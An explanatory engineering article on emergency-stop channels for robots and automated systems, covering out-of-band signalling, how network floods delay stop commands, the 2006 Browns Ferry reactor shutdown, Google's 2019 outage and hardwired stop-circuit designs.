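# Emergency stops for autonomous AI systems: keeping the stop channel separate from the data path

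## What is an emergency stop, and what makes its channel out-of-band?

An emergency stop is a function, triggered by one human action, that brings a system to a safe state and overrides its other functions. A familiar example is the red mushroom-shaped button on factory machinery. Robots, vehicles and industrial plants also have emergency stops, and those for software and AI systems are often called, more loosely, "kill switches". Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, use that term for any mechanism that lets an organisation rapidly shut down a process it believes is contributing to a harmful event. All these stops depend on a stop channel, which is everything between the person who triggers the stop and the part that removes power, motion, access or computation. The system also has a data path, which is the bus, network or queue that carries its ordinary high-volume traffic.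 Designers can keep the two separate or run them over the same link.

*AVD* (Chandra, Thareja and George, 2026) describes a scaled-down prototype wheelchair from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that a remote caregiver drives over the public internet. A single link carries video from four cameras and readings from a laser scanner to the driver, and it carries the driver's commands, including any command to halt, back to the chair. By the paper's estimate, one camera produces about 38 times as much data as the scanner. Streaming from all four cameras at full resolution saturated the wireless connection, so the designers now let the side views drop to 10 frames a second under load while the front view holds 15. With the cameras running, a command took 200 to 350 milliseconds to get from the driver's dashboard to the controller that moves the wheels. At the intended top speed of 2 km/h,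 the chair travels 11 to 19 centimetres in that time, which is tolerable, but on a saturated link commands can wait behind video for much longer.

The chair also has a stop button for the occupant or an attendant. The button is wired to a small second computer, the safety controller, and bypasses the internet link, the main computer and the dashboard, so it works however busy the link is. The remote driver may be the only one to notice a hazard, but has to send the halt command through the same connection as the video.

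### The four parts of a stop channel

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output elements. For a system that people operate from a distance, a division into four parts is more useful: a trigger, a transmission path, a part that carries out the stop, and a confirmation that the system has stopped. Each can fail while the other three work.

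The trigger is usually a button, and it can fail if it is out of reach. ISO requires an emergency stop to be available and operational at all times. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) applies a similar requirement to the flap stop, a hinged yellow flap with a red button on it that covers the start and stop contacts of a small machine such as a bench drill. Hitting the button pushes the flap against the stop contact, but the Commission does not accept the device as an emergency stop because a user can leave the flap open. Spot, a four-legged commercial robot, has its physical stop button at the rear of the chassis, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*, so only someone close to the robot can press it. For AI systems, Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the party with technical control over a kill switch may be neither the developer nor the owner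 of the technology, so anyone who wants to stop the system must first find out whom to contact.

Transmission carries the command from the trigger to the part that acts. It may be half a metre of wire, a radio signal, or a message that crosses several networks and waits in several queues. Wires can break, and radio signals can fade or meet interference. A working network can still fail to deliver the command in time if other traffic has filled it.

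The part of an emergency stop that carries out the command can be a relay, a power switch, a brake or a piece of software, and if it is broken, the command has no effect. On the wheelchair, this part is the safety controller. Chandra and colleagues list its crash as an open gap in their design, because a controller that freezes with its motor-enable output switched on leaves the motors live. The button's separate wire doesn't help, because it ends at the frozen controller. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a rescue robot, built at the Technical University of Darmstadt, that avoids this dependence. Buttons on its arm are wired to interrupt the enable line of the motor power switches directly, whether or not the board's microcontroller is working.

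Confirmation matters most to people who cannot see the machine. The wheelchair's front camera picture reached the dashboard roughly 400 to 600 milliseconds late, so a remote driver watching the screen waits about 600 to 950 milliseconds to see whether a halt command has worked. A dashboard that changes to "stopped" as soon as it sends the request can also mislead the operator, because it shows the same word whether or not the machine received anything. *A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling* (2026) proposes a dashboard that shows the requested mode and the active mode separately, along with the age of the last command the rover accepted. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes a comparable feature on Spot, a state report that lists every hardware and software stop on the robot by name with its current setting. For AI systems, Feldgoise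 and colleagues say that anyone issuing a shutdown order has to work out how to verify that the intervention worked, but they leave that question open.

### In-band and out-of-band

The terms for shared and separate paths come from telephone engineering. In the middle of the twentieth century, long-distance exchanges controlled one another with audible tones on the same lines that carried speech. A continuous tone, commonly at 2,600 hertz, marked a line as idle. Because that frequency is within the range of the voice channel, callers could produce it too. A caller who did so was still connected, but the distant exchange treated the line as idle, and the caller could then send the tones that routed a new call without paying. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how John Draper, a phone hacker, found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right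 tone.

Callers could control the exchange with tones because speech and control shared one channel, and AT&T could not change that by altering the tones, complicating them or trying to keep them secret. Signaling System 7, a standard that telephone companies adopted in the 1980s, moved the control messages onto a separate channel. After that, whistling into the phone had no effect because the exchange no longer took instructions from the voice line. The change required little extra capacity, since a single 64-kilobit-per-second channel is usually enough to set up and clear the calls on a large number of voice channels.

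Signalling is in-band when it travels over the same path as the ordinary data, and out-of-band when its path does not depend on that one. In-band signalling caused trouble for the telephone companies mainly because callers could imitate the control signals. An in-band emergency stop has the same weakness, since someone who can write to the data path may be able to send a false stop or a false release. Ordinary traffic can also crowd out the stop command without anyone intending harm, a danger that mattered less to the telephone companies.

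Whether a stop channel is out-of-band depends on the data path in question and on who is pressing the button. The remote driver's halt command reaches the wheelchair over the internet link, so it is in-band, while the occupant's button is out-of-band because it doesn't use that link. Spot's chassis button does not depend on the network, but client programs maintain the robot's software stop through the same set of network services they use to fetch camera images. A manufacturer that advertises "an independent emergency stop" may mean only the stop that a bystander can reach.

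### Three degrees of separation

A stop channel is most fully separate when it has its own wires or radio. The robot Athena has a Wi-Fi access point for remote control and monitoring, and a separate handheld stop transmitter that uses three other wireless protocols (Bluetooth Low Energy, ESP-NOW and the longer-range LoRa). Fabian and colleagues toggled the stop a thousand times in each of five situations. The mean delay was 8 milliseconds at 12 metres in line of sight and 33 milliseconds through a stone wall. With only LoRa switched on, it was 249 milliseconds, and the longest single delay was 268. They timed the stop's release rather than its activation, because the motor supply takes a moment to discharge and would have made the measurement less precise. The trials showed that the separate transmitter is fast, but they varied only obstacles and distance, not the load on the robot's Wi-Fi,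 so the case for its independence from a flooded data path rests on the design. The parts cost about 83 euros.

A designer who has only one link can still reserve part of it for stop commands. The rover design gives video a separate bandwidth budget from command and health messages, so a large image stream cannot delay a stop request indefinitely. This approach suits teleoperation because video needs far more bandwidth than commands. In the farm robot study *BYON* (2025), a video stream compressed to a modest quality took 4.2 megabits per second in one direction, while the other direction carried only small command messages. The serial line that carries all commands between the wheelchair's two computers runs at 115,200 bits per second, less than 3 percent of that video stream. Reserving a few percent of a link for stop commands therefore takes very little bandwidth from the video. The reservation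 keeps other traffic from crowding out the stop command, but it does not help if the link itself fails.

Priority on a shared link is the weakest of the three arrangements. The equipment sends a stop command ahead of other waiting traffic but reserves no capacity for it. This works as long as every device along the route recognises the priority mark and acts on it, which is a fair assumption on a machine's internal network but not on the public internet.

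Priority in transmission is different from priority of authority. The wheelchair ranks its sources of command in a strict order: the stop button, the automatic obstacle stop, the occupant's joystick, and the remote driver. This ranking determines which command the wheelchair follows once two have arrived, but it doesn't affect how long a command from the remote driver waits behind camera frames.

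### What the machine does when the command arrives

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. In a category 0 stop, which Schneider Electric describes as uncontrolled, the equipment immediately cuts power to the motors and other actuators, and the machine coasts, drops or brakes mechanically. In a category 1 stop, which is controlled, the machine brings itself to rest under power, and then the power goes off. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards, as when a robot arm pauses and holds its position.

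An emergency stop may be category 0 or category 1. ISO leaves the choice to a risk assessment of the particular machine, and Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, lists the same two in its guidance. Category 2 is for ordinary operation. It leaves the motors powered, so a fault in the drive or its software can restart them when the person who pressed the button may have a hand inside the machine.

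The categories fit mobile robots fairly well. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a software stop for Spot with a level named CUT, which removes motor power immediately, and a level named SETTLE_THEN_CUT, in which the robot tries to halt and sit down before the power goes off. These are close to categories 0 and 1. Athena's handheld transmitter has a "soft" stop that may be useful, but it leaves the power on, so it is not an emergency stop under the machinery standards. The wheelchair's stop button does not yet qualify either, because it only latches a zero-drive command in the safety controller's firmware, and the planned hardwired cut of motor power has not been added.

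The category also determines how much of the machine must work for the stop to succeed. Category 0 needs only a switch that opens. Category 1 needs the motors, controller and power supply to keep working while the machine slows down, so for a second or two it relies on equipment that may be the reason for the stop.

### Two ways to be wrong

A stop channel can fail to stop the machine when someone needs it to, or it can stop the machine when nothing is wrong, which is called a false stop. Most measures against one of these errors make the other more likely. For example, a raised collar around the button keeps a passing elbow from pressing it, but also makes it harder to hit in a hurry. The European Commission in principle does not accept a full collar, though a manufacturer may show by testing that a particular one is suitable. IDEC, a switch manufacturer, cites an ISO 13850 rule to avoid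 shrouds unless they are necessary to prevent accidental presses and no other measure is practicable.

A design that treats silence as a command to stop makes the same choice when it sets its time limit. A longer limit prevents some false stops but lets the robot run for longer after a real loss of contact. Athena's receiver cuts the motors if it receives nothing for 300 milliseconds. Its two faster radio protocols send the stop's state about 20 times a second, so around six messages in a row must be lost before the robot stops. LoRa sends about nine messages a second, so two consecutive losses are enough when it is the only protocol getting through. Chandra and colleagues considered limits of three to five missed messages at ten a second and chose five, which adds about 11 centimetres of travel at 2 km/h compared with three.

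False stops also cause problems. If a client program fails to check in on time, Spot turns off its motor power, and Boston Dynamics warns that an abrupt cut makes the robot drop. Users can avoid this by allowing more time between check-ins, up to 65,530 seconds (about 18 hours) for the check-in that the robot's firmware verifies. With a setting near that limit, losing the link would no longer stop the robot soon enough to be useful.

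The ISO standard requires a design that lets the operator decide to press the button without weighing the consequences. An operator who knows that the robot will fall over, or that a production line will take a day to restart, has a reason to hesitate, and it is the designer's job to remove that reason.

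## How does a flood keep a stop command from arriving?

A flood is more traffic than a link or a device can handle. It can come from a broken device that transmits without pause, a surge of ordinary use, or a denial-of-service attack, in which someone deliberately sends junk traffic. A stop command on the same network may wait too long in a queue, or a switch may discard it because the queue is full. The command may also reach a device that is too busy reading other packets to act on it. On larger networks, a flood can cut the connections that routers use to work out where to send packets, which leaves the command without a route.

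### Waiting behind other traffic

Ethernet networks carry data in frames that usually hold up to 1,500 bytes. When frames reach a switch faster than it can send them out, the switch holds them in a buffer and normally sends them in order of arrival. A stop command of a few dozen bytes takes only microseconds to transmit, but it must wait until the switch has sent the frames ahead of it.

Engineers estimate the wait with a queueing model called M/M/1. Frames arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate λ, and a single link sends them at an average rate μ, with transmission times that also vary at random. (The two Ms stand for "memoryless" and the 1 for the single link.) As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time W between a frame's arrival and the end of its transmission is

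W = 1/(μ − λ)

On average, a new frame has L frames ahead of it. Each of those frames takes 1/μ to send, and so does the new one, so the average time a frame stays is W = (L + 1)/μ. The average number of frames present also equals the arrival rate λ times the average stay, so L = λW. Substituting λW for L and solving for W gives the formula W = 1/(μ − λ).

A link running at 100 megabits per second sends a 1,500-byte frame (12,000 bits) in 120 microseconds, so it can send 8,333 such frames a second. At half load it has room for another 4,167 a second, and the mean delay is 1/4,167 of a second, or 240 microseconds. At 99 percent load it has room for only 83 more, and the mean delay rises to 12 milliseconds. Delays in this model follow an exponential distribution, so one frame in a hundred takes more than 4.6 times the mean.

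| Load on the link | Mean delay | Delay exceeded by 1 frame in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 ms | 1.1 ms |
| 80% | 0.6 ms | 2.8 ms |
| 90% | 1.2 ms | 5.5 ms |
| 99% | 12 ms | 55 ms |

These delays hardly matter for a slow machine. The remotely driven wheelchair described earlier travels less than a centimetre farther in an extra 12 milliseconds. They matter more for a robot arm moving at 2 metres per second, which covers 11 centimetres in 55 milliseconds.

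The model can overestimate or underestimate the delay. If every frame has the same length, the mean delay at 99 percent load is about 6 milliseconds, not the 12 that the model predicts. But real traffic tends to come in bursts, which can cause long delays even when the average load is low. Suppose a camera produces 30 compressed 100-kilobyte pictures a second, and each picture reaches the switch all at once over a faster port. The average load on the 100-megabit link is only 24 percent, for which the formula gives a mean delay of 0.16 milliseconds. However, each picture takes 8 milliseconds to drain, and a stop command that arrives just behind one waits for nearly all of that time.

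Modern wired Ethernet carries traffic both ways at once, with a separate queue for each direction, so video leaving a robot does not delay an incoming stop command. The main risk to that command is other traffic travelling toward the robot, such as software updates, other devices' messages or an attack. On Wi-Fi, both directions take turns on the same radio channel, so outgoing video competes with incoming commands.

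### When the buffer is full

Once frames arrive faster than the link can send them, the formula no longer applies. The queue grows until the buffer is full, and the switch starts discarding new frames. If traffic for a 100-megabit link arrives at ten times the link's capacity, a buffer of 1 megabyte fills in about 9 milliseconds. Any frame that still gets in waits 80 milliseconds while the link sends the 8 million bits ahead of it.

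The same buffer delays a stop command longer on a slower link. At 5 megabits per second, typical of a modest mobile connection, a full megabyte takes 1.6 seconds to clear, and the wheelchair would roll about 90 centimetres in that time. A smaller buffer shortens the wait but loses more frames in short bursts. In a sustained overload, buffer size does not affect the loss rate, because the link can carry only so much. If data arrives at twice the link's capacity, half of it is lost, and at ten times capacity, 90 percent is lost.

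Sending the stop command several times makes it more likely to arrive, but a severe flood requires many copies. If each copy has a 10 percent chance of getting through and the losses are independent, the chance that at least one of five copies arrives is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Reaching 99 percent takes 44 copies. In a milder overload, at twice the link's capacity, each copy has a 50 percent chance, so five copies give 97 percent and seven give just over 99.

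Packet losses are seldom independent. Five copies of a stop command sent within a millisecond are likely to reach the buffer when it is about equally full, and if all five are dropped or all five get through, sending five is no better than sending one. Spacing the copies out helps when the flood comes in bursts, but the machine keeps moving while the sender waits.

Many programs rely on TCP, the internet protocol that resends lost packets, to repeat the message. TCP treats loss as a sign of congestion and doubles its wait after each failure. This helps the network as a whole but delays urgent messages. With a first wait of one second, the standard value for a new connection, TCP resends the message after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. The sender therefore needs 15 seconds to make the five attempts that yield 41 percent.

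The stop command is less likely to arrive if the operator's program has to open a secure connection first. With TCP and TLS 1.3, the current version of the usual encryption protocol, at least three packets have to reach the machine in turn: one to open the connection, one to begin the encryption, and one with the command. If 90 percent of packets sent to the machine are lost, the chance that all three arrive on the first attempt is one in a thousand. A connection opened before the flood avoids most of this problem if it stays open.

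### A device that hangs while the link still has room

A link with plenty of spare capacity can still deliver packets faster than the receiving device can read them. Mogul and Ramakrishnan (1996) explained and measured this in *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel*. In the operating systems they studied, each arriving packet triggered an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor drop its current task and attend to the network card. The interrupt routine did a little work on the packet and placed it in a queue, where lower-priority software was supposed to process it later.

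The arrangement works well when packets are infrequent. As the rate rises, the processor spends more of its time on interrupts, until it has none left for the software that empties the queue. The queue fills, and the interrupt routine discards each new packet after spending time on it. Mogul and Ramakrishnan call this state receive livelock. Unlike a deadlocked machine, a livelocked one recovers when the traffic falls, but until then the processor is fully occupied and does nothing useful.

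The limit depends on processing time per packet. If the interrupt work for each packet takes 100 microseconds, 10,000 packets a second take up all of the processor's time, however small the packets are. Small packets are the worst case because more of them fit on the link.

Mogul and Ramakrishnan used a workstation as a router between two 10-megabit Ethernets and sent it packets carrying four bytes of data each. With a firewall program inspecting every packet, the router performed poorly above 2,000 packets a second. At about 6,000, or 40 percent of the roughly 14,880 the Ethernet could carry, it forwarded nothing. They had picked the slowest machine of its type to make the effect easy to see, and the figures are a poor guide to today's computers. But links have also become faster. At 100 megabits per second, the smallest frames can arrive every 6.7 microseconds, which gives a 100-megahertz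 microcontroller, such as might be used in a robot's motor drive, 672 clock cycles to handle each one.

The remedy was to make interrupts only start a polling routine, which collected packets in small batches and gave each task its turn. Further interrupts stayed off until the backlog was cleared. When the queue for the firewall program was three-quarters full, the modified system stopped accepting packets until the program caught up, and the network card discarded the surplus before the processor spent any time on it. With these changes, the router kept forwarding at close to its best rate under any load the researchers could produce.

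Mogul and Ramakrishnan then ran an ordinary computing task on the improved router and flooded it again. The router forwarded packets at full speed, but the task made no measurable progress. A controller in this condition would look healthy to anyone watching its network traffic, yet a stop routine that ran as an ordinary program would never get processor time. They solved this by capping the share of processor time that packets could take. The machine then responded well to someone sitting at it, but a person logged in over the network still had trouble because the network card dropped many of their packets. The changes affected when the system dropped packets but not which ones it dropped, so a stop command would have had no better chance of getting through than any packet in the flood.

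### Browns Ferry, August 2006

A flood of this kind contributed to the shutdown of a nuclear reactor, Unit 3 at Browns Ferry in Alabama. Two large pumps circulate water through the core of this boiling-water reactor, and an electronic drive sets the speed of each pump. In 2006 the controllers of both drives were connected to the plant's internal Ethernet network, which ran at 10 megabits per second. On 19 August both pumps stopped. In an information notice to plant operators, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2007) reported that investigators found that the drive controllers had stopped responding, and that the controller of a water-purification system on the same network had failed at the same moment.

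The plant's owner concluded that excessive network traffic had made the drive controllers malfunction. Its staff tested the controllers and confirmed that they could fail at traffic levels the existing network could carry. According to the NRC's notice, every packet on a basic network goes to every device, and each device has to spend time reading a packet to find out whether it is the intended recipient. Too many packets, even ones meant for other devices, can delay a device's response to new commands or lock it up.

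Losing both pumps left the reactor at high power with little water flow. Its power output can become unstable in that condition, and plant procedures required the operators to shut it down by hand. The plant's same-day report, in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 21, 2006* (2006), records that the pumps were lost at 11:05 and that every control rod went fully into the core. It lists the reactor at 100 percent power beforehand, while a later NRC letter gives 40 percent at the time of the shutdown. The two figures are compatible because a boiling-water reactor's power drops when its circulation pumps stop.

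Operators at Browns Ferry start a scram, the emergency shutdown of a reactor, by pressing two pushbuttons (Lochbaum 2012, *Fission Stories #107*). Turning the reactor's mode switch to "shutdown" has the same effect, according to the unit's technical specifications, which the NRC holds. Idaho National Laboratory's *General Electric RPS System Description*, which covers the protection system in reactors of this make, describes what happens next. The buttons cut the current to a set of relays in control room cabinets, and the relays cut the current to two small valves for each control rod. The valves then release the air pressure that has been holding larger valves shut, and stored water under pressure pushes the rods into the core. Loss of electrical power to the relay circuits also produces a shutdown signal.

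That sequence does not involve Ethernet. The laboratory based its description on another plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, but it reports that all General Electric plants except one have relay-based shutdown logic, and Browns Ferry 3 has the same type of reactor as Peach Bottom. These facts strongly suggest, but do not prove, that the buttons at Browns Ferry did not depend on the flooded network. This is consistent with a letter to two members of Congress in which the regulator, the NRC (2007), reported that all safety-related systems had worked as designed and cited its rule that credible failures in other systems must not prevent a safety system from working.

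The flood had stopped the pumps, which made a shutdown necessary. If the scram command had travelled over the same network to the same sort of controller, the flood could have blocked it too. The relays protected only the command, not the mechanism that inserts the control rods. In June 1980 operators pressed the scram buttons on this same unit, and 76 of its 185 control rods failed to go fully in, probably because of a blocked drain pipe. Lochbaum recounts that it took four attempts and about 15 minutes to insert them all.

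Nobody established where the traffic in 2006 came from. The purification controller was a possible source because a device with faulty memory can transmit continuously, and The Register's *'Data storm' blamed for nuclear plant shutdown* (2007) presented it as the apparent cause. But the owner could not tell whether the controller had flooded the network or had been disrupted by traffic from elsewhere, which the controller's manufacturer thought more likely. When Congress asked, the NRC said it had not conclusively determined the source. It did rule out an attack from outside, since the controllers had no remote access and the plant network had no connection to outside networks.

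The owner disconnected the drive controllers from the network before restarting Unit 3, and did the same at Unit 2. It later put firewalls in front of the drive and purification controllers to limit the traffic reaching them, and neither measure required knowing the source of the flood.

### When the flood cuts the route

Network equipment also has to exchange messages to keep the network running. Mogul and Ramakrishnan pointed out that a livelocked router may lose or delay these messages, and its neighbours may then wrongly mark a link as failed and pass the error on.

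The most important messages of this kind on the internet belong to the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share which addresses they can reach. Two neighbouring routers keep a BGP session open over a TCP connection by sending each other short "keepalive" messages. If a router receives nothing for a set period, it closes the session and stops using all the routes it received from that neighbour. The session is usually in-band, meaning it runs over the same link as the traffic it directs, so a flood on that link can break it.

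Routers commonly send a keepalive every 60 seconds and end the session if they hear nothing for 180 seconds. If a link is losing 90 percent of its packets and the routers don't prioritize their own messages, the next keepalive goes out 60 seconds after the last message that got through, leaving TCP two minutes to deliver it. Starting with a one-second wait and doubling it after each failure, TCP can make seven attempts, at 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds. The chance that all seven fail is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. If one succeeds, the clock restarts and the session faces about the same odds again, so it is unlikely to last through a long flood.

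*Losing Control of the Internet* (Schuchard, Vasserman and colleagues, 2010) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. Earlier researchers had shown that ordinary data traffic alone could disconnect a pair of routers, without the attacker breaking into either. Schuchard and colleagues proposed coordinating such disconnections in many places. When a session closes, the routers on both sides announce the change, and other routers have to revise their tables. Traffic moves to other links, the flooded link clears, the session reopens, and the attackers can close it again. The internet was designed to route around local failures, but the announcements of each failure spread globally. In a poster on the work, Schuchard and colleagues argued that too many of these events could disrupt the routers at the internet's core.

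Losing the route is worse for a stop command than losing packets. A command sent over a congested link may still arrive, and sending more copies raises the chance that one does. If there is no route, every copy fails until the routers find another path. This can happen even when the operator and the machine both have uncongested connections, because the break may be somewhere between them.

### Google's outage of 2 June 2019

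On Sunday 2 June 2019, Google's network lost much of its capacity in the United States, and the congestion also affected the tools engineers needed to repair it. The trouble started in the control software, not with a flood of traffic. In its incident report, Google Cloud (2019) traced it to an automated maintenance job that began at 11:45 Pacific time. The job was meant for one location, but two configuration errors and a software bug caused it to shut down the programs that manage the network in several locations at once.

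Google had designed the network to keep running for a while without those programs, and it did for a few minutes. Then the BGP routes between some of the affected sites disappeared. Sloss (2019) wrote the next day in *An update on Sunday's service disruption* that the affected regions had stopped using more than half of their network capacity. The remaining capacity could not carry all the traffic, and customers began to notice between 11:47 and 11:49.

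The engineers received an alert within two minutes of the start of the outage, but according to Google Cloud, tools competing for the congested network "significantly hampered" their search for the cause. Their backup plans worked but took time. Some engineers travelled to secure facilities that Google had built to withstand catastrophic failures, and the company lowered the priority of less important traffic to make room. Google's monitoring was also affected, so for part of the outage the engineers had difficulty telling how far the damage extended. The outage therefore impaired both transmission and confirmation, two of the parts of a stop channel described earlier.

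At 13:01, after identifying the cause, the engineers halted the maintenance software. This was in effect a stop command to a malfunctioning automated system, issued 76 minutes after the system had started to do harm. It is impossible to tell from Google's account how much of that delay was due to congestion, because the engineers also had to work out what to halt, which they would have had to do even with a perfect stop channel.

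Halting the software did not restore the network, because shutting down every copy of the control programs in a location had also erased their configuration. Engineers had to rebuild it and began distributing the new configuration at 14:03. Capacity started to return at 15:19, and full service resumed at 16:10. The disruption lasted between 3 hours 19 minutes and 4 hours 25 minutes, depending on the region. Congestion also slowed the recovery, according to Sloss, but the lost configuration would have made it long anyway.

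The routes were thus lost before the congestion began, the reverse of the attack that Schuchard and colleagues described. The flood later cut some BGP control sessions as well, on the private links that connect customers' own networks to Google, where packet loss in the worst regions was between 50 and 100 percent. Google's planned repairs dealt mostly with the original fault. It also promised to test its emergency tools against such network failures and to let the network run longer without its control programs.

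### What priority queueing cures and what it leaves

Priority queueing prevents nearly all the delay and loss that a flood causes for stop commands inside a switch. The switch keeps urgent frames in a separate queue and empties that queue first, so a stop command waits only for the frame already being sent. On a 100-megabit link with 1,500-byte frames, that wait is at most 120 microseconds, compared with 80 milliseconds behind a full buffer. On the 5-megabit link, the longest wait falls from 1.6 seconds to 2.4 milliseconds. Bulk traffic can also no longer fill the space that the urgent queue uses, so it no longer causes stop commands to be dropped.

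Marking packets as urgent protects a stop command only while urgent traffic stays small. If every application marks its packets as urgent, the urgent queue becomes no faster than an ordinary one. An attacker who can set the mark can also flood the urgent queue directly. On the public internet, devices along the route may ignore the mark.

Priority in the network does much less for an overloaded receiver. A switch can send the stop command first, but it still delivers the rest of the flood, and a device that has already hung will not read the command. The drive controllers at Browns Ferry needed to receive fewer packets, and the firewalls were meant to ensure that. A switch can serve the same purpose by limiting how many packets per second it passes to a small device. Some network cards can also sort urgent packets into a separate queue before the processor handles them, which helps if the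 processor reads that queue first.

Routing sessions fall somewhere in between. Network operators can give keepalives priority over customers' data, which makes it much harder for a flood to close a session. Priority cannot restore a route that was lost for another reason, as at Google, where the routes disappeared because the control software had stopped.

Google's network did prioritize traffic that day. Sloss wrote that it correctly dropped large, less time-sensitive flows to protect small, urgent ones, and for users of services such as Search the effects were slight and brief. The engineers' tools still suffered. Google did not give the tools' priority in either of its accounts, but the decision to lower the priority of other traffic suggests that it was not high enough. Raising it would only partly solve the problem, because a network under strain discards large flows first. A stop command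 is tiny and easy to protect, but the logs, video and measurements that people use to decide what to stop are large.

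## How is a dedicated stop channel built?

A designer can avoid most of the problems of a busy network by giving the stop command its own channel. On factory machinery, that channel is usually a loop of wire. A power supply, typically 24 volts, sends a small current through the emergency stop button to a safety relay in the control cabinet, which lets the motors run only while the current flows. The button's contacts are normally closed, so they conduct until someone presses the button and forces them apart. A cut cable, a loose terminal or a dead power supply also interrupts the current and stops the machine. Engineers call this design de-energise-to-stop. With normally open contacts, the button would have to start a current to stop the machine, and a broken wire could go unnoticed until someone needed the button.

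A single loop can still fail dangerously if a crushed cable brings its two wires into contact, because current then bypasses the button and pressing it does nothing. Emergency stop buttons therefore often have two sets of contacts, each on its own circuit. Each circuit holds one switch closed inside the safety relay, and the machine runs only while both switches are closed, so opening either circuit stops it. If only one circuit opens when someone presses the button, the machine still stops, but the relay detects the mismatch and blocks a restart until both circuits have opened and closed together.

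The safety relay's outputs power the coils of two contactors, heavy switches placed one after the other in the motor supply. A spring opens each contactor when its coil loses current. If one contactor's contacts weld shut, the other still cuts the power. An auxiliary contact on the welded contactor then stays in the wrong position, which keeps the safety relay from starting the machine again. For a category 1 stop, a timer holds the contactors closed for a second or two while the drive brakes, then opens them whether or not the drive has finished.

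The button stays down until someone twists it or pulls it out. Releasing it must not restart the machine, because somebody may still be inside. Restarting usually requires pressing a separate reset button and then giving an ordinary start command. The loop shares no cable, network switch or processor with the data path. It may share the cabinet's power supply, but losing that supply stops the machine.

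### Replacing the safety relay with computers

In *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, Wen and Tan (2026) tried to perform the safety relay's function in software. Their prototype, built at Chalmers University of Technology with support from Volvo Group, is meant for autonomous vehicles in places such as ports and mines. A mushroom button with two normally closed contacts feeds two different processors, and each independently determines whether to stop. Every 5 milliseconds, each processor sends the other its result in a 32-bit message. If the results differ for 30 milliseconds, or valid messages stop arriving for that long, the processors treat it as a fault. Leaving either the stopped or the fault state requires a deliberate reset and a repeat of the start-up checks.

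ISO 13849-1, the standard they followed, grades safety functions from performance level a to e. Level d allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours of continuous operation (about 1,140 years) and one per million hours (about 114 years). The grade depends on the layout of the channels, how often each one fails dangerously, what share of those failures the system detects, and what protects the two channels from failing together.

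The prototype reached level d in Category 3, a layout in which no single fault disables the stop. Its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that its self-checks detect, was 96 percent for one channel and 93 percent for the other. Under the standard, a designer can claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100 years for each channel. At that rate, an undetected dangerous failure would occur about once in 2,500 years in the first channel and once in 1,400 years in the second. The design also scored 80 points for its measures against common-cause failure, above the required 65.

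These figures are estimates that Wen and Tan derived from the standard's tables and from failure-rate data. They injected faults by typing commands that set the fault flags directly, so the tests showed how the prototype reacts once it has detected a fault, not whether it would detect a real one. Both processors sit on the same chip, and the outputs only light lamps, with no final circuit that combines them or cuts power. The rating describes the decision logic, and a vehicle would still need a reliable way to carry out its decisions.

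That final circuit would have to allow motion only while the prototype's stop signal is off and a second, "healthy" signal is on. The stop signal is on when someone has pressed the button, but it is off both in normal running and after an internal fault. The healthy signal goes off after a fault. A circuit that used only the stop signal would treat a failed processor as normal running and allow the machine to move.

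The data path can also affect a software-based stop through shared hardware. Wen and Tan note that when safety functions share hardware with ordinary functions, ISO 13849-1 requires proof that the ordinary functions cannot block or delay the safety response.

### Hardware and software stops on one robot

A buyer can rarely tell from a robot's list of stop functions which ones depend on its main computer. *EMU Configuration*, the manual for the emergency unit in Husarion's Panther robot, gives enough detail to tell them apart. The Panther is a wheeled robot for research and outdoor work.

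| Trigger | How it works | Needs the main computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the rear panel | Acts on the emergency unit | No |
| External stop input | Opens a normally closed circuit | No |
| Motor controller fault | Sends an error signal to the unit | No |
| Computer watchdog | Acts when the computer's regular messages cease | No, it acts when the computer fails |
| Software call, web interface or gamepad | A program on the computer ceases its messages on request | Yes |

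The software stops use the same mechanism as the watchdog: the emergency unit stops the robot when the computer stops sending messages. A crash therefore stops the robot, but if a flood delays the stop request while the program keeps sending its regular messages, the robot keeps driving. The rear button works whether the computer has crashed or the request is delayed.

By default, pressing the emergency stop button brakes the motors and leaves the robot switched on. An internal switch can make the button cut the robot's power completely, but then nobody can control the robot until it restarts. The unit also has a relay for attached equipment, such as an arm. The relay's contacts are in the same position when the robot is off as when the emergency stop is active, so a correctly wired arm stops if the robot's battery dies.

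The stop may be separate from the data path while the reset is not. In the Panther's default setting, a software call clears the latch once the trigger has gone, and the web interface can send that call. A flood of traffic on the data path can only delay the reset, which leaves the robot stopped, but whoever sends the reset may be unable to see who is standing beside the robot. In another setting, someone must also reset the physical button or, if the user has enabled it, the external input. A third setting, which Husarion calls the least safe, clears the latch automatically when the trigger ends.

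### The separate radio stop

A mobile robot cannot travel far while wired to a stop button, so many robots use a handheld stop transmitter and a dedicated receiver on the chassis. On the Panther, the receiver connects to the external stop input. The manual recommends using a relay contact that stays closed only while the relay has power, so if the receiver loses power, the circuit opens and the robot stops.

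García, Barber and Salichs (2014), in *Design and Development of a Wireless Emergency Start and Stop System*, built a dedicated stop channel from an Arduino microcontroller board and an XBee radio module. They required the emergency system and its radio to work in parallel with the robot's main control and independently of it. Because several people might hold handsets, the robot also had to track how many were in use and detect any lost connections.

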